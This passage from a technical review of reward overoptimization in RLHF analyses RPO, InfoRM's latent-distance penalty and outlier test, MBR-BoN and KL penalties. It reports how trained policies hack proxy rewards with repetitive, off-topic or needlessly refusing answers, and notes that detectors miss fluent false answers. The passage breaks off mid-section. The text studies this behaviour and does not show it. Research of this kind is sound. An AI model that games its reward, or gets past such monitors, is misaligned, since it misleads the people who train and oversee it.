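Here $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels, which is high when $r$ fits them badly. AdvPO confines the adversary to a region around the learned reward, whereas RPO penalizes the adversary for contradicting the labels. A larger $\eta$ makes this penalty relatively smaller and the objective more pessimistic.

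To simplify this, Liu and colleagues first swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward function, the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best achievable value of reward minus KL penalty is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, which leaves

$$\min_r\Big\{\mathcal{L}_D(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y')\big]\Big\}.$$

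Solving the formula for $\pi_r$ for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x).$$

Substituting this for $r(x,y')$ cancels $Z_r(x)$, a sum over every possible response that nobody could compute. The baseline makes this cancellation possible. $Z_r(x)$ also drops out of $\mathcal{L}_D$, which depends only on score differences. Apart from a constant, what remains is a loss on the policy's own parameters $\theta$:

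$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the loss from Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward. The added term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, so other papers often call the method DPO+SFT. With preferred responses as the baseline, the added term requires almost no extra computation, because DPO already computes their log probabilities.

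### Preferred responses or the SFT model

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with one prompt and three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The last row of the table is for the same loss with the SFT model as the baseline and $\eta=\beta=1$.

| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
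| SFT model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| One possible DPO solution | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RPO, preferred responses as baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| RPO, SFT model as baseline | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

DPO's loss is lowest when $b$ has zero probability and $a$ has any positive probability, so the remaining probability can go to $c$, which nobody judged. Either baseline prevents this.

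The difference between the baselines extends beyond this example. If a policy can set every response's probability freely, RPO gives a response that nobody compared exactly its probability under the baseline, because DPO's loss depends on that response only through the compared ones. That probability is the SFT model's if the SFT model is the baseline, and zero if the preferred responses are. Zero is right for $c$ here because $c$ is bad, but $c$ would also get zero if it were the best answer. In a real language model, responses share parameters, so these are tendencies and not exact results.

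### What the guarantee requires

Liu and colleagues prove that the max-min policy does nearly as well as any target policy $\pi$ that the data cover. Write $\Delta_r = r(x,y)-r(x,y')$ for the lead of one response over another, and $\Delta_{r^*}$ for the true lead. Their coverage coefficient is

$$C = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim D}\big[(\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

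$C$ is small if any reward function that is nearly right about the labelled pairs is also nearly right about the target's average lead over the baseline. The shortfall is at most proportional to $(C^2+1)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons, plus a term that grows with the target's KL divergence from the reference policy. The guarantee needs only partial coverage, meaning that the data must cover the target but may be useless for judging every other policy.

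The bound also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards. For $R=5$ this is about 22,000, so the theorem does not help in deciding how many labels to buy.

The data have to cover the baseline, but the baseline doesn't have to be good. Preferred responses are in the data by construction, while the SFT model's outputs may not be if the labelled responses came from other models. Even with preferred responses as the baseline, the dataset needs comparisons between answers like the target's and answers like the baseline's. Liu and colleagues argue that it will have them if the two responses in each pair are of similar quality, since either could then have been preferred. If experts wrote every preferred response and a weak model wrote every rejected one, the dataset would have no comparisons between two good answers.

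A more serious gap between the theorem and the method is that swapping the maximum and the minimum requires a convexity condition on the set of reward functions. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee can fail without it. In the paper's example, a safe response has a known reward of 0.5, and two rare responses are missing from the data. One reward function gives the rare responses rewards of 1 and 0, and the other reverses them. A cautious policy chooses the safe response. After the swap, the adversary must choose one of the functions first, and the policy then chooses the rare response to which that function gives a reward of 1. If the set also contained the average of the two functions, the adversary could choose that, and neither rare response would have a higher reward than the safe one.

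Neural networks don't generally satisfy the condition. For small $\beta$, the gamble loses at least 1/16 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, with probability at least 6%, assuming ties break the wrong way. Huang and colleagues use the reference policy as the baseline. Using preferred responses instead wouldn't help here, because both reward functions agree on everything in the data.

### Experiments

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters. One started from a Mistral model fine-tuned on about 200,000 GPT-3.5 Turbo dialogues, and was trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The other started from a Gemma model fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, and was trained on Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K, a mixture of preference datasets. The baseline was the preferred responses, with $\eta=0.005$. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 picks a model's answers over those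 of a GPT-4 version, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Test | Mistral: SFT / DPO / RPO | Gemma: SFT / DPO / RPO |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 5.09 / 7.28 / 7.38 | 7.27 / 7.69 / 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, % | 4.69 / 17.27 / 21.01 | 4.61 / 13.69 / 13.85 |
| The same, adjusted for length, % | 7.19 / 21.15 / 23.28 | 8.35 / 15.36 / 15.51 |

On held-out prompts from the training datasets, RPO beat DPO by 56% to 44% with Mistral and by 54% to 46% with Gemma. Each comparison used 150 GPT-4 judgements, so chance could explain either margin. In a separate Gemma run, RPO reached 49.9% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 45.3% for DPO, and the two scored the same on a basic set of programming problems. RPO looks slightly better than DPO in these experiments, most clearly with Mistral.

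The log probability of preferred responses fell steadily during DPO training. This can happen because DPO's loss decreases as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, even if both become less likely. Under RPO, the log probability stayed notably higher with both models. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall under DPO to overoptimization and interpret the higher values under RPO as a sign that it mitigates the problem. But RPO's extra term directly raises this log probability, so the improvement shows that the term works as intended and is little evidence of true quality. Tracking a gold reward over training would have been a better test.

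### When the labels are noisy

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) lists inexperience, inattention, personal bias, unclear context and deliberate falsification as causes of wrong labels. If random errors flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the preferred responses keep $1-2\varepsilon$ of their original margin over the average labelled response. With 30% of labels flipped, they keep 40%. The flips lower the baseline but don't reduce its coverage, because the same responses remain in the data.

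With few comparisons per prompt, a single wrong label can make the trained policy worse than the SFT model. In the three-response example, an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks $b$ over $a$ 38% of the time. When that happens, RPO with preferred responses puts all its probability on $b$, and the average true reward falls to 0.5, below the SFT model's 0.68. With the SFT model as the baseline, it falls to 0.56. Preferred responses are therefore riskier in this example, but they still do better when averaged over both possible labels, at 0.81 against 0.70.

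*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) analyses rarely compared responses and finds that the direction of the error matters. When a bad response wins a comparison by luck, DPO can come to favour it. A supervised term helps because one lucky win is a small part of the set of preferred responses. The paper proves this for its own method, POWER, which includes a length-adjusted version of the term.

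RPO's supervised term doesn't help when a good response loses a comparison by chance. The response never appears among the preferred ones, so both parts of RPO's loss push its probability down. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case in which the initial model is already the best available. Training it with DPO+SFT has at least a 10% chance of lowering reward by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the weight on the supervised term. With the SFT model as the baseline, a large enough weight would prevent this drop by holding the policy near its starting point, though the policy would also learn less from correct labels.

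Random flips alone may not be very harmful. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% lowered plain DPO's win rate against a fixed opponent only slightly, from 83.0% to 79.6%. That experiment didn't include RPO's supervised term. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects DPO's loss for a known flip rate, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate vary between examples. If only the preference loss were corrected, RPO's supervised term would still train the policy to imitate the mislabelled winners.

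### Results from other groups

Rashidinejad and Tian also compared DPO+SFT, which uses preferred responses as the baseline, with plain DPO on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, then win rates on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of general instructions.

| Prompts and source of responses | DPO, % | DPO+SFT, % |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing dataset | 18.5 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 7.9 |
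| HelpSteer2, initial model's outputs | 40.9 / 29.6 | 39.9 / 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, existing dataset | 22.5 / 13.3 | 19.1 / 9.5 |
| UltraFeedback, initial model's outputs | 44.2 / 38.4 | 46.0 / 39.0 |

The supervised term helped in only one of the four settings. The third row uses the same preference dataset as Liu and colleagues' Mistral experiment but shows the opposite result, perhaps because of the different starting model or the weight on the term. POWER also imitates preferred responses, and it beat DPO on length-adjusted AlpacaEval in all four settings, so imitation isn't necessarily the problem.

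DPO+SFT also came last in a comparison in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026). After training on UltraFeedback, the DPO+SFT model beat the initial model on 69.7% of AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts with Llama and 72.4% with Mistral. The paper's method, PEPO, reached 76.1% and 87.2%. PEPO trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability.

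Barla and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a lost guarantee, because UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, not the SFT model. This is a good objection to using the SFT model as the baseline, but it seems too strong as an objection to using preferred responses. RPO needs only samples of preferred responses, which the dataset supplies, and Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't assume that the SFT model generated the pairs. The missing convexity is a better reason to doubt that the guarantee applies.

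PEPO's theory uses another baseline, the average of all labelled responses, both preferred and rejected. This baseline is lower than one based on the preferred responses alone, but it comes from the labelled data and doesn't change when a label flips.

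## InfoRM: distance to the outputs of the supervised fine-tuned model

AdvPO and RPO both use the labelled pairs while the policy trains. Miao and colleagues use them only beforehand, to train a reward model called InfoRM. During reinforcement learning, they measure how far each response lies from a sample of the SFT model's outputs and subtract from its reward a penalty that grows with the distance. They also offer a proof that this penalty is a form of pessimism about the reward. The proof would support replacing the labelled pairs with SFT outputs as a reference set only if the labelled responses were samples from the SFT model. In the experiments, the labelled responses came from other models.

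### A reward model with a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model computes its score from an embedding with thousands of features. InfoRM squeezes the prompt and response into 128 or 256 features first. For each feature, the encoder outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$. Drawing every feature from its normal distribution gives a latent vector $z$, and a small neural network, the decoder, converts $z$ into a reward. Training maximizes the average over labelled pairs of

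$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) \;-\; \beta_{\mathrm{IB}} \sum_{y \in \{y^+,\,y^-\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The second term penalizes the encoder for describing a response in detail. For one feature, the penalty is $\tfrac12(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$, which is zero when $m=0$ and $s=1$. If that holds for every response, the feature is pure noise. A response with $m=2$ and $s=0.5$ has a penalty of about 2.3, or 0.23 at the recommended weight of 0.1. Training therefore tends to keep a feature only if it raises the log-likelihood of the choices by more than its weighted penalty.

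InfoRM is a version of the information bottleneck, a method for learning representations that contain as much information as possible about a label and as little as possible about everything else. Miao and colleagues use it to remove features that are irrelevant to human preference, but the objective counts a feature as relevant only if it helps to predict the labels in the preference dataset. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, length helps to predict the labels, and the bottleneck removes it only if other features supply the same information about the labels with less information about everything else. In practice, policies trained on InfoRM did write much shorter responses than policies trained on a standard reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* targets named biases such as length, sycophancy and format more directly,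 by minimizing the information that the reward carries about them.

InfoRM also generalizes somewhat better than a standard reward model. On held-out Anthropic pairs, the two models' accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other in seven of eight comparisons. On four benchmarks from other sources, InfoRM was more accurate in all sixteen comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.2 points.

### The penalty and the outlier test

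Miao and colleagues call their penalty IBL, for information bottleneck latent regularization. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \gamma \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}\Big],$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the latent vectors of SFT responses, pooled across prompts, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance. A developer computes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ once before training, and the reward model produces $z$ anyway when it scores a response. So the penalty needs no copy of the SFT model in memory, unlike a KL penalty, which needs the SFT model's probability for each token.

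The same distance gives a measure of how badly a policy is hacking its reward. The test relies on the chi-squared rule from the earlier two-feature example, which assumes normally distributed features. With $k$ latent features, it works as follows:

1. Compute the squared distance $D^2$ of each of the policy's responses from the SFT outputs.
2. Find the probability $p$ that a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom exceeds $D^2$.
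3. Flag the response as an outlier if $p$ is below a threshold such as 0.01.

The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP. With a threshold of 0.01, the SFT model's own outputs should have a MOP of about 1%.

With 128 features, the cutoff for $D^2$ is about 168, so the test flags responses at a distance above 13.0 from the mean. A typical SFT response is already about 11.3 away, because small deviations in 128 directions add up. At $\gamma = 0.1$, its penalty is about 1.1, compared with 1.3 for a response at the cutoff. The penalty would be zero only at the mean, where almost no SFT responses lie. IBL therefore pulls the policy towards the centre of the SFT distribution rather than only keeping it within that distribution. The test wouldn't detect this, because a policy whose responses were all close to the mean would have a MOP of zero.

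Real latent vectors aren't exactly normally distributed, so Miao and colleagues discard SFT responses outside a high-probability region before estimating the distribution. They also apply a mapping that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish. Discarding the outlying SFT responses shrinks the estimated covariance, which increases every other response's distance. The nominal 1% is therefore unlikely to be accurate, and MOP is more useful for comparing policies or following one through training than as an absolute rate.

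An earlier index, from *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It groups the policy's outputs into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT output, and adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size. Unlike MOP, the index grows with the number of responses in the sample, because it is a sum.

### Do hacked responses stand out?

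The main experiments used Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned each on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, and trained reward models on the Anthropic HH pairs. They then ran PPO on Anthropic HH prompts, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data, in which users try to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question.

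With all four models and on prompts from fifteen datasets, the hacked responses lay much farther from the SFT outputs than the same policies' other responses did. MOP stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as outliers appeared. The choice of distance also mattered. In a comparison on Llama 2 and one dataset, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses.

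The sixty combinations of model and dataset are closer to four experiments than to sixty, because the fifteen datasets supplied only the test prompts and the reward models and policies were all trained on the same Anthropic data. Most of the evidence consists of plots of the distances, which show a clear separation but give no rate of missed or false detections.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), from the same group, reports something closer to a detection rate. Two expert annotators checked its automatic labels and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of cases in general dialogue. For summarization, GPT-4 couldn't reliably recognize hacking with simple instructions, so the group used InfoRM's latent space as the detector, and the annotators agreed with it on 95% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels are consistent. But the annotators worked from predefined descriptions of hacking,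 which for dialogue were much like GPT-4's three criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria cover everything that matters. For example, a fluent, relevant and false answer meets none of them. The experiments therefore support using distance to detect conspicuous failures, but don't show whether it detects subtle ones.

The result also depends on the bottleneck. In the latent space of a standard reward model, responses were more dispersed, and outliers weren't reliable signs of hacking. Miao and colleagues conclude that IBL and MOP apply only to InfoRM's latent space. A developer can still use InfoRM to monitor a policy trained against another reward model. On Llama 2, using MOP to decide when to stop training against a standard reward model gave better results than adding a KL penalty.

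### Comparison with a KL penalty

Miao and colleagues trained some policies on InfoRM with IBL and others with a KL penalty towards the SFT model, and GPT-4 compared their responses. The table shows the percentages of IBL wins, ties and losses.

| Base model | Anthropic-Helpful: win / tie / loss | Anthropic-Harmless: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
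| Llama3-8B | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7 / 33.4 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 39.5 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 / 31.8 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 40.9 / 27.5 |

IBL won by 34 to 46 points on helpfulness prompts but by only 4 to 6 on harmlessness prompts. Against InfoRM with no penalty, IBL won by 3 to 12 points on helpfulness prompts but by 15 to 26 on harmlessness prompts.

IBL's main benefit over the KL penalty in these experiments may be that it does less harm where no penalty is needed. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone showed no obvious hacking. Adding IBL changed little there, while the KL penalty seems to have done a lot of damage. On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still allowed some hacking, the two penalties seem to have helped about equally.

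Miao and colleagues explain this by noting that a KL penalty constrains the probability of each token. Two phrasings of the same answer can have very different probabilities under the SFT model but similar latent vectors. The tuning of the KL coefficient is another possible explanation. Miao and colleagues chose it by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, and trained each policy on both kinds of prompt, so a coefficient strong enough to prevent hacking on harmlessness prompts may have been too strong for the others.

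Even with the bottleneck, InfoRM still needs a penalty. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without one lost to a standard reward model with a KL penalty when the base model was Qwen2.5 (29.7% wins to 37.8% losses), and lost narrowly when it was Llama 3 (25.1% to 27.3%). IBL matters less when hacking is less likely. In a separate test with twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM alone by 2.3 and 8.7 points, smaller margins than in any of the four main experiments.

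### The claimed equivalence with pessimism

An appendix to the paper argues that IBL is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. The argument has the same structure as AdvPO's, but its final result has SFT outputs in place of AdvPO's labelled responses.

It starts by assuming that the reward is linear in the latent vector, $r = \phi^{\top} z$, with a fixed encoder. This is already an approximation, because InfoRM's decoder is a nonlinear network. The next line bounds the error in the learned head $\hat\phi$:

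$$(\phi^* - \hat\phi)^{\top} S_{\mathrm{pair}}\, (\phi^* - \hat\phi) \le B, \qquad S_{\mathrm{pair}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^{\top}.$$

The paper states only that some such $B$ exists, which is true of any two heads. The standard results it cites are informative because they specify how large $B$ must be. Unlike AdvPO's $M_D$, $S_{\mathrm{pair}}$ uses the differences between paired responses, which are what the labels constrain.

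The crucial step replaces $S_{\mathrm{pair}}$ with a matrix computed from SFT outputs, $S_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}$. Multiplying out the differences gives

$$S_{\mathrm{pair}} = \sum_i z_i^+ (z_i^+)^{\top} + \sum_i z_i^- (z_i^-)^{\top} - \sum_i z_i^+ (z_i^-)^{\top} - \sum_i z_i^- (z_i^+)^{\top} \approx 2\,S_{\mathrm{SFT}}.$$

If every labelled response is an independent draw from the SFT distribution, each of the first two sums is approximately $S_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. If the features also have mean zero, the last two sums are approximately zero. Miao and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that developers typically build preference datasets from SFT outputs, citing OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. They defend the second by arguing that the bottleneck pulls latent vectors towards a normal distribution centred on zero.

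Swapping the two responses in a pair leaves $S_{\mathrm{pair}}$ unchanged, so it doesn't depend on which one was preferred. It therefore doesn't matter that preferred responses are better than average and so don't follow the SFT distribution, even when both responses in each pair came from the SFT model. The mean doesn't need to be zero either, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the covariance of a single draw whatever the mean is, and IBL uses the covariance around the mean.

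The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The covariance of SFT outputs comes partly from differences between prompts and partly from differences between answers to the same prompt. Subtracting one response from the other cancels the first part, so $S_{\mathrm{pair}}$ reflects only the second.

Suppose that one feature is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, half of the prompts are harmful, and the SFT model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. The feature's variance across all SFT outputs is 0.25, so the proof would give the paired differences a variance of 0.5. Their actual variance is about 0.04, because two answers to the same prompt are nearly always both refusals or both non-refusals. The labels therefore contain little information about whether refusing is good, even though the pooled SFT outputs make refusals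 look well covered. The bottleneck may reduce this problem, because training tends to remove features that depend only on the prompt, which don't affect any comparison under a linear reward. But it wouldn't remove refusal, which varies mostly from prompt to prompt but still affects preferences.

Next, the proof considers the worst head in the plausible region. It equates the policy's average reward under a single worst head with the average of each response's reward under its own worst head:

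$$\min_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{\top} z\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\phi}\, \phi^{\top} z\Big].$$

AdvPO optimizes the left-hand side. IBL corresponds to the right, which is generally lower because it penalizes each response separately. So at most, the proof links IBL to the more cautious kind of pessimism. Miao and colleagues then use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality correctly to obtain

$$\min_{\phi}\, \phi^{\top} z = \hat\phi^{\top} z - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{z^{\top} S_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{-1}\, z}.$$

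This penalty measures distance from zero, but IBL measures distance from the SFT mean $\mu$, so the last step replaces $z$ with $z - \mu$ inside the penalty. If the mean were zero, as the proof assumed earlier, the replacement would change nothing. The theory behind RPO offers a better justification, in which the SFT model is the baseline as well as the reference set. If the adversary's objective is the policy's reward minus the SFT model's average reward, $z - \mu$ appears automatically, and the extra term $\hat\phi^{\top}\mu$ doesn't depend on the policy.

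With these repairs, the argument holds for a linear reward model if the labelled pairs came from the SFT model and that model's average features are roughly the same for every prompt.

### Where the labelled pairs came from

The experiments don't meet the first of these conditions. The SFT models are Llama, Mistral and Qwen models fine-tuned on ShareGPT. The reward models were trained on pairs from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which were collected at Anthropic, mostly using its own models with 52 billion parameters. One batch of pairs came from the initial models, a second from models whose outputs an early preference model had filtered, and a third from models trained with reinforcement learning and updated roughly weekly. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to elicit harmful responses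 and picked the more harmful of two at each turn, which produced conversations very unlike ordinary use of ChatGPT.

So $S_{\mathrm{pair}}$ need not be twice $S_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. A weaker guarantee holds if the labelled pairs vary enough in every direction in which SFT outputs vary. If $S_{\mathrm{pair}}$ is at least $c$ times $S_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ in every direction, the error bound still holds with $B/c$ in place of $B$, and a sufficiently large IBL penalty is still pessimistic. The penalty is then more cautious than necessary in directions that the labels cover well.

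The earlier two-feature example shows how large the mismatch can be. The labelled responses had variances of 1 for length and 4 for technical wording, and the SFT outputs had variances of 4 and 0.25. If the two responses in a pair are independent, the paired differences have variances of 2 and 8, so $c$ is 0.5. An IBL penalty strong enough for length is eight times too large for technical wording. Reducing $\gamma$ to correct the penalty on technical wording would make the penalty on length eight times too small, so no single value of $\gamma$ works for both features.

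In the experiments, IBL still reduced hacking and beat a KL penalty with all four models despite the mismatch, but the theory doesn't explain this success. One likely reason is that the hacked responses were extreme. Long, repetitive or preachy text is far from ordinary SFT outputs, and probably far from the labelled responses too, so comparing it with either set might have flagged it.

The labelled data also affect the distance indirectly, by determining which features the encoder keeps. The bottleneck pulls the labelled responses' latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, so a response's distance from zero in latent space is a rough measure of its distance from the labelled data, even without an SFT sample.

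This would make it easy to test the choice of reference set, by estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the Anthropic responses and leaving everything else unchanged. Miao and colleagues varied the distance measure, the reward model, $\beta_{\mathrm{IB}}$ and $\gamma$, but measured every distance from SFT outputs. Their results therefore can't show whether SFT outputs are a better reference set than the labelled pairs or just a good enough one.

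In a 2024 simulation, Miao and colleagues had already used a setting that satisfies the proof's main assumption. They sampled both responses in each pair from the SFT model, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and labelled them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With 25% of the labels deliberately flipped, a standard reward model led to overoptimization, while the gold score kept rising under InfoRM. Raising the KL penalty coefficient with the standard reward model helped up to 0.001 but reduced final performance beyond that. The experiment predates IBL, so it supports the bottleneck but not the IBL penalty.

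### A separate reference set for each prompt

InfoRM pools SFT outputs from all prompts into one distribution, so a response that is unusual for its prompt can look ordinary. In the refusal example, a refusal is only one standard deviation from the average across all prompts, but about seven from the average of the SFT model's answers to a harmless prompt. InfoRM's encoder reads the prompt as well as the response, so it could learn to represent an unnecessary refusal differently from a justified one, but the distance formula doesn't ensure this.

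Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, use only samples for the same prompt. Their method, MBR-BoN, is best-of-n sampling from the reference policy with an added similarity term. Of the $N$ responses, it chooses

$$\arg\max_{y}\; R(x,y) + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y'} U(y,y'),$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward, the sum runs over all $N$ responses, and $U$ measures how similar two responses are. In the experiments, $U$ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings in a general-purpose sentence encoder. With $\beta=0$, this is ordinary best-of-n. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that picks the response most similar on average to the others.

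For example, suppose three of four responses have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The average similarity, including each response's similarity of 1 to itself, is 0.725 for the first three and 0.325 for the fourth. To win, the fourth response needs a reward lead of more than 0.2 when $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 8 when $\beta = 20$.

Jinnai and colleagues prove that the similarity term measures closeness to the reference policy in Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A policy that always gives one response $y$ has all its probability in one place, so there is only one way to spread it over the $N$ samples. If the distance between two responses is defined as $-U$, the Wasserstein distance is therefore minus the average similarity between $y$ and the samples.

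This distance is quite different from one based on probabilities. On AlpacaFarm prompts, a response's average similarity to the others correlated at between −0.56 and −0.85 with its distance from the centre of the samples, while its log probability under the reference policy correlated at most 0.10 with that distance. Best-of-n with a KL penalty mostly did no better than ordinary best-of-n. These results fit Miao and colleagues' explanation of why IBL did better than KL, since "I will" and "I'll" differ in probability but hardly at all in meaning.

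The main experiments used 128 responses per prompt from each of two language models, and three proxy reward models whose rankings correlated only weakly (0.32 to 0.40) with a gold model's. In most settings, MBR-BoN chose responses with higher gold scores than best-of-n or minimum Bayes risk decoding did. DPO also produced better policies when MBR-BoN, rather than best-of-n, chose the preferred responses.

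These gains depend on choosing $\beta$ well. Jinnai and colleagues chose it by consulting the gold model on a development set, though about ten prompts were enough. For one proxy, OASST, the best value on all three datasets was 20, the largest they tried, so a heavier weight on similarity might have worked as well or better. Yu and colleagues' mathematics results raised a similar doubt, because selecting typical responses worked about as well without the reward model.

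MBR-BoN also works on an easier problem than IBL. All its candidates are samples from the reference policy, so it only has to choose between more and less typical SFT outputs. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can write responses that the SFT model would almost never produce. Applying the same idea during training would require a new set of reference samples for every prompt, whereas IBL computes one mean and one covariance in advance. The similarity term doesn't use the labelled data, either directly or through the encoder. It can identify a response as unusual for the prompt, but it can't show whether the reward model learned to judge responses of that kind.

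## KL and chi-squared penalties toward the reference policy

MBR-BoN's similarity term keeps responses close to what the SFT model would write, but it doesn't use the labelled data. The KL penalty used in most RLHF training has the same effect and the same limitation. It keeps the reward model reliable only if the labelled pairs cover the responses near the reference policy that the penalty still allows. Recent theoretical work formalizes this condition and suggests that a penalty based on chi-squared divergence suits it better, though the experimental support for chi-squared is less clear.

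### The best policy under a KL penalty

The best policy under a KL penalty already appeared in RPO's derivation. For a single prompt, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove that no policy does better, substitute the rearranged formula, $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$, into the objective. For any policy $\pi$, this gives

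$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. For any two responses,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

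*GARDO* (2025), which applies the formula to image generators, notes that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on the proxy reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output whose proxy reward is 0.5 higher is about 148 times as likely as the other, whether the difference is real or a reward-model error.

The labelled pairs affect this result only through $r$. Suppose annotators compared a thousand responses like $y_1$ and none like $y_2$. If the two have the same score and the same reference probability, they also have the same probability under the best policy, because the penalty doesn't account for the missing evidence about $y_2$.

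The best KL-penalized policy keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among answers to a prompt that have the same score. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses this fact to study tasks where an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. If 5% of the accepted answers to a prompt are wrong under the reference policy, 5% are also wrong under the best KL-penalized policy, although it produces accepted answers more often.

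### How far each penalty lets the policy move

The chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference policy is

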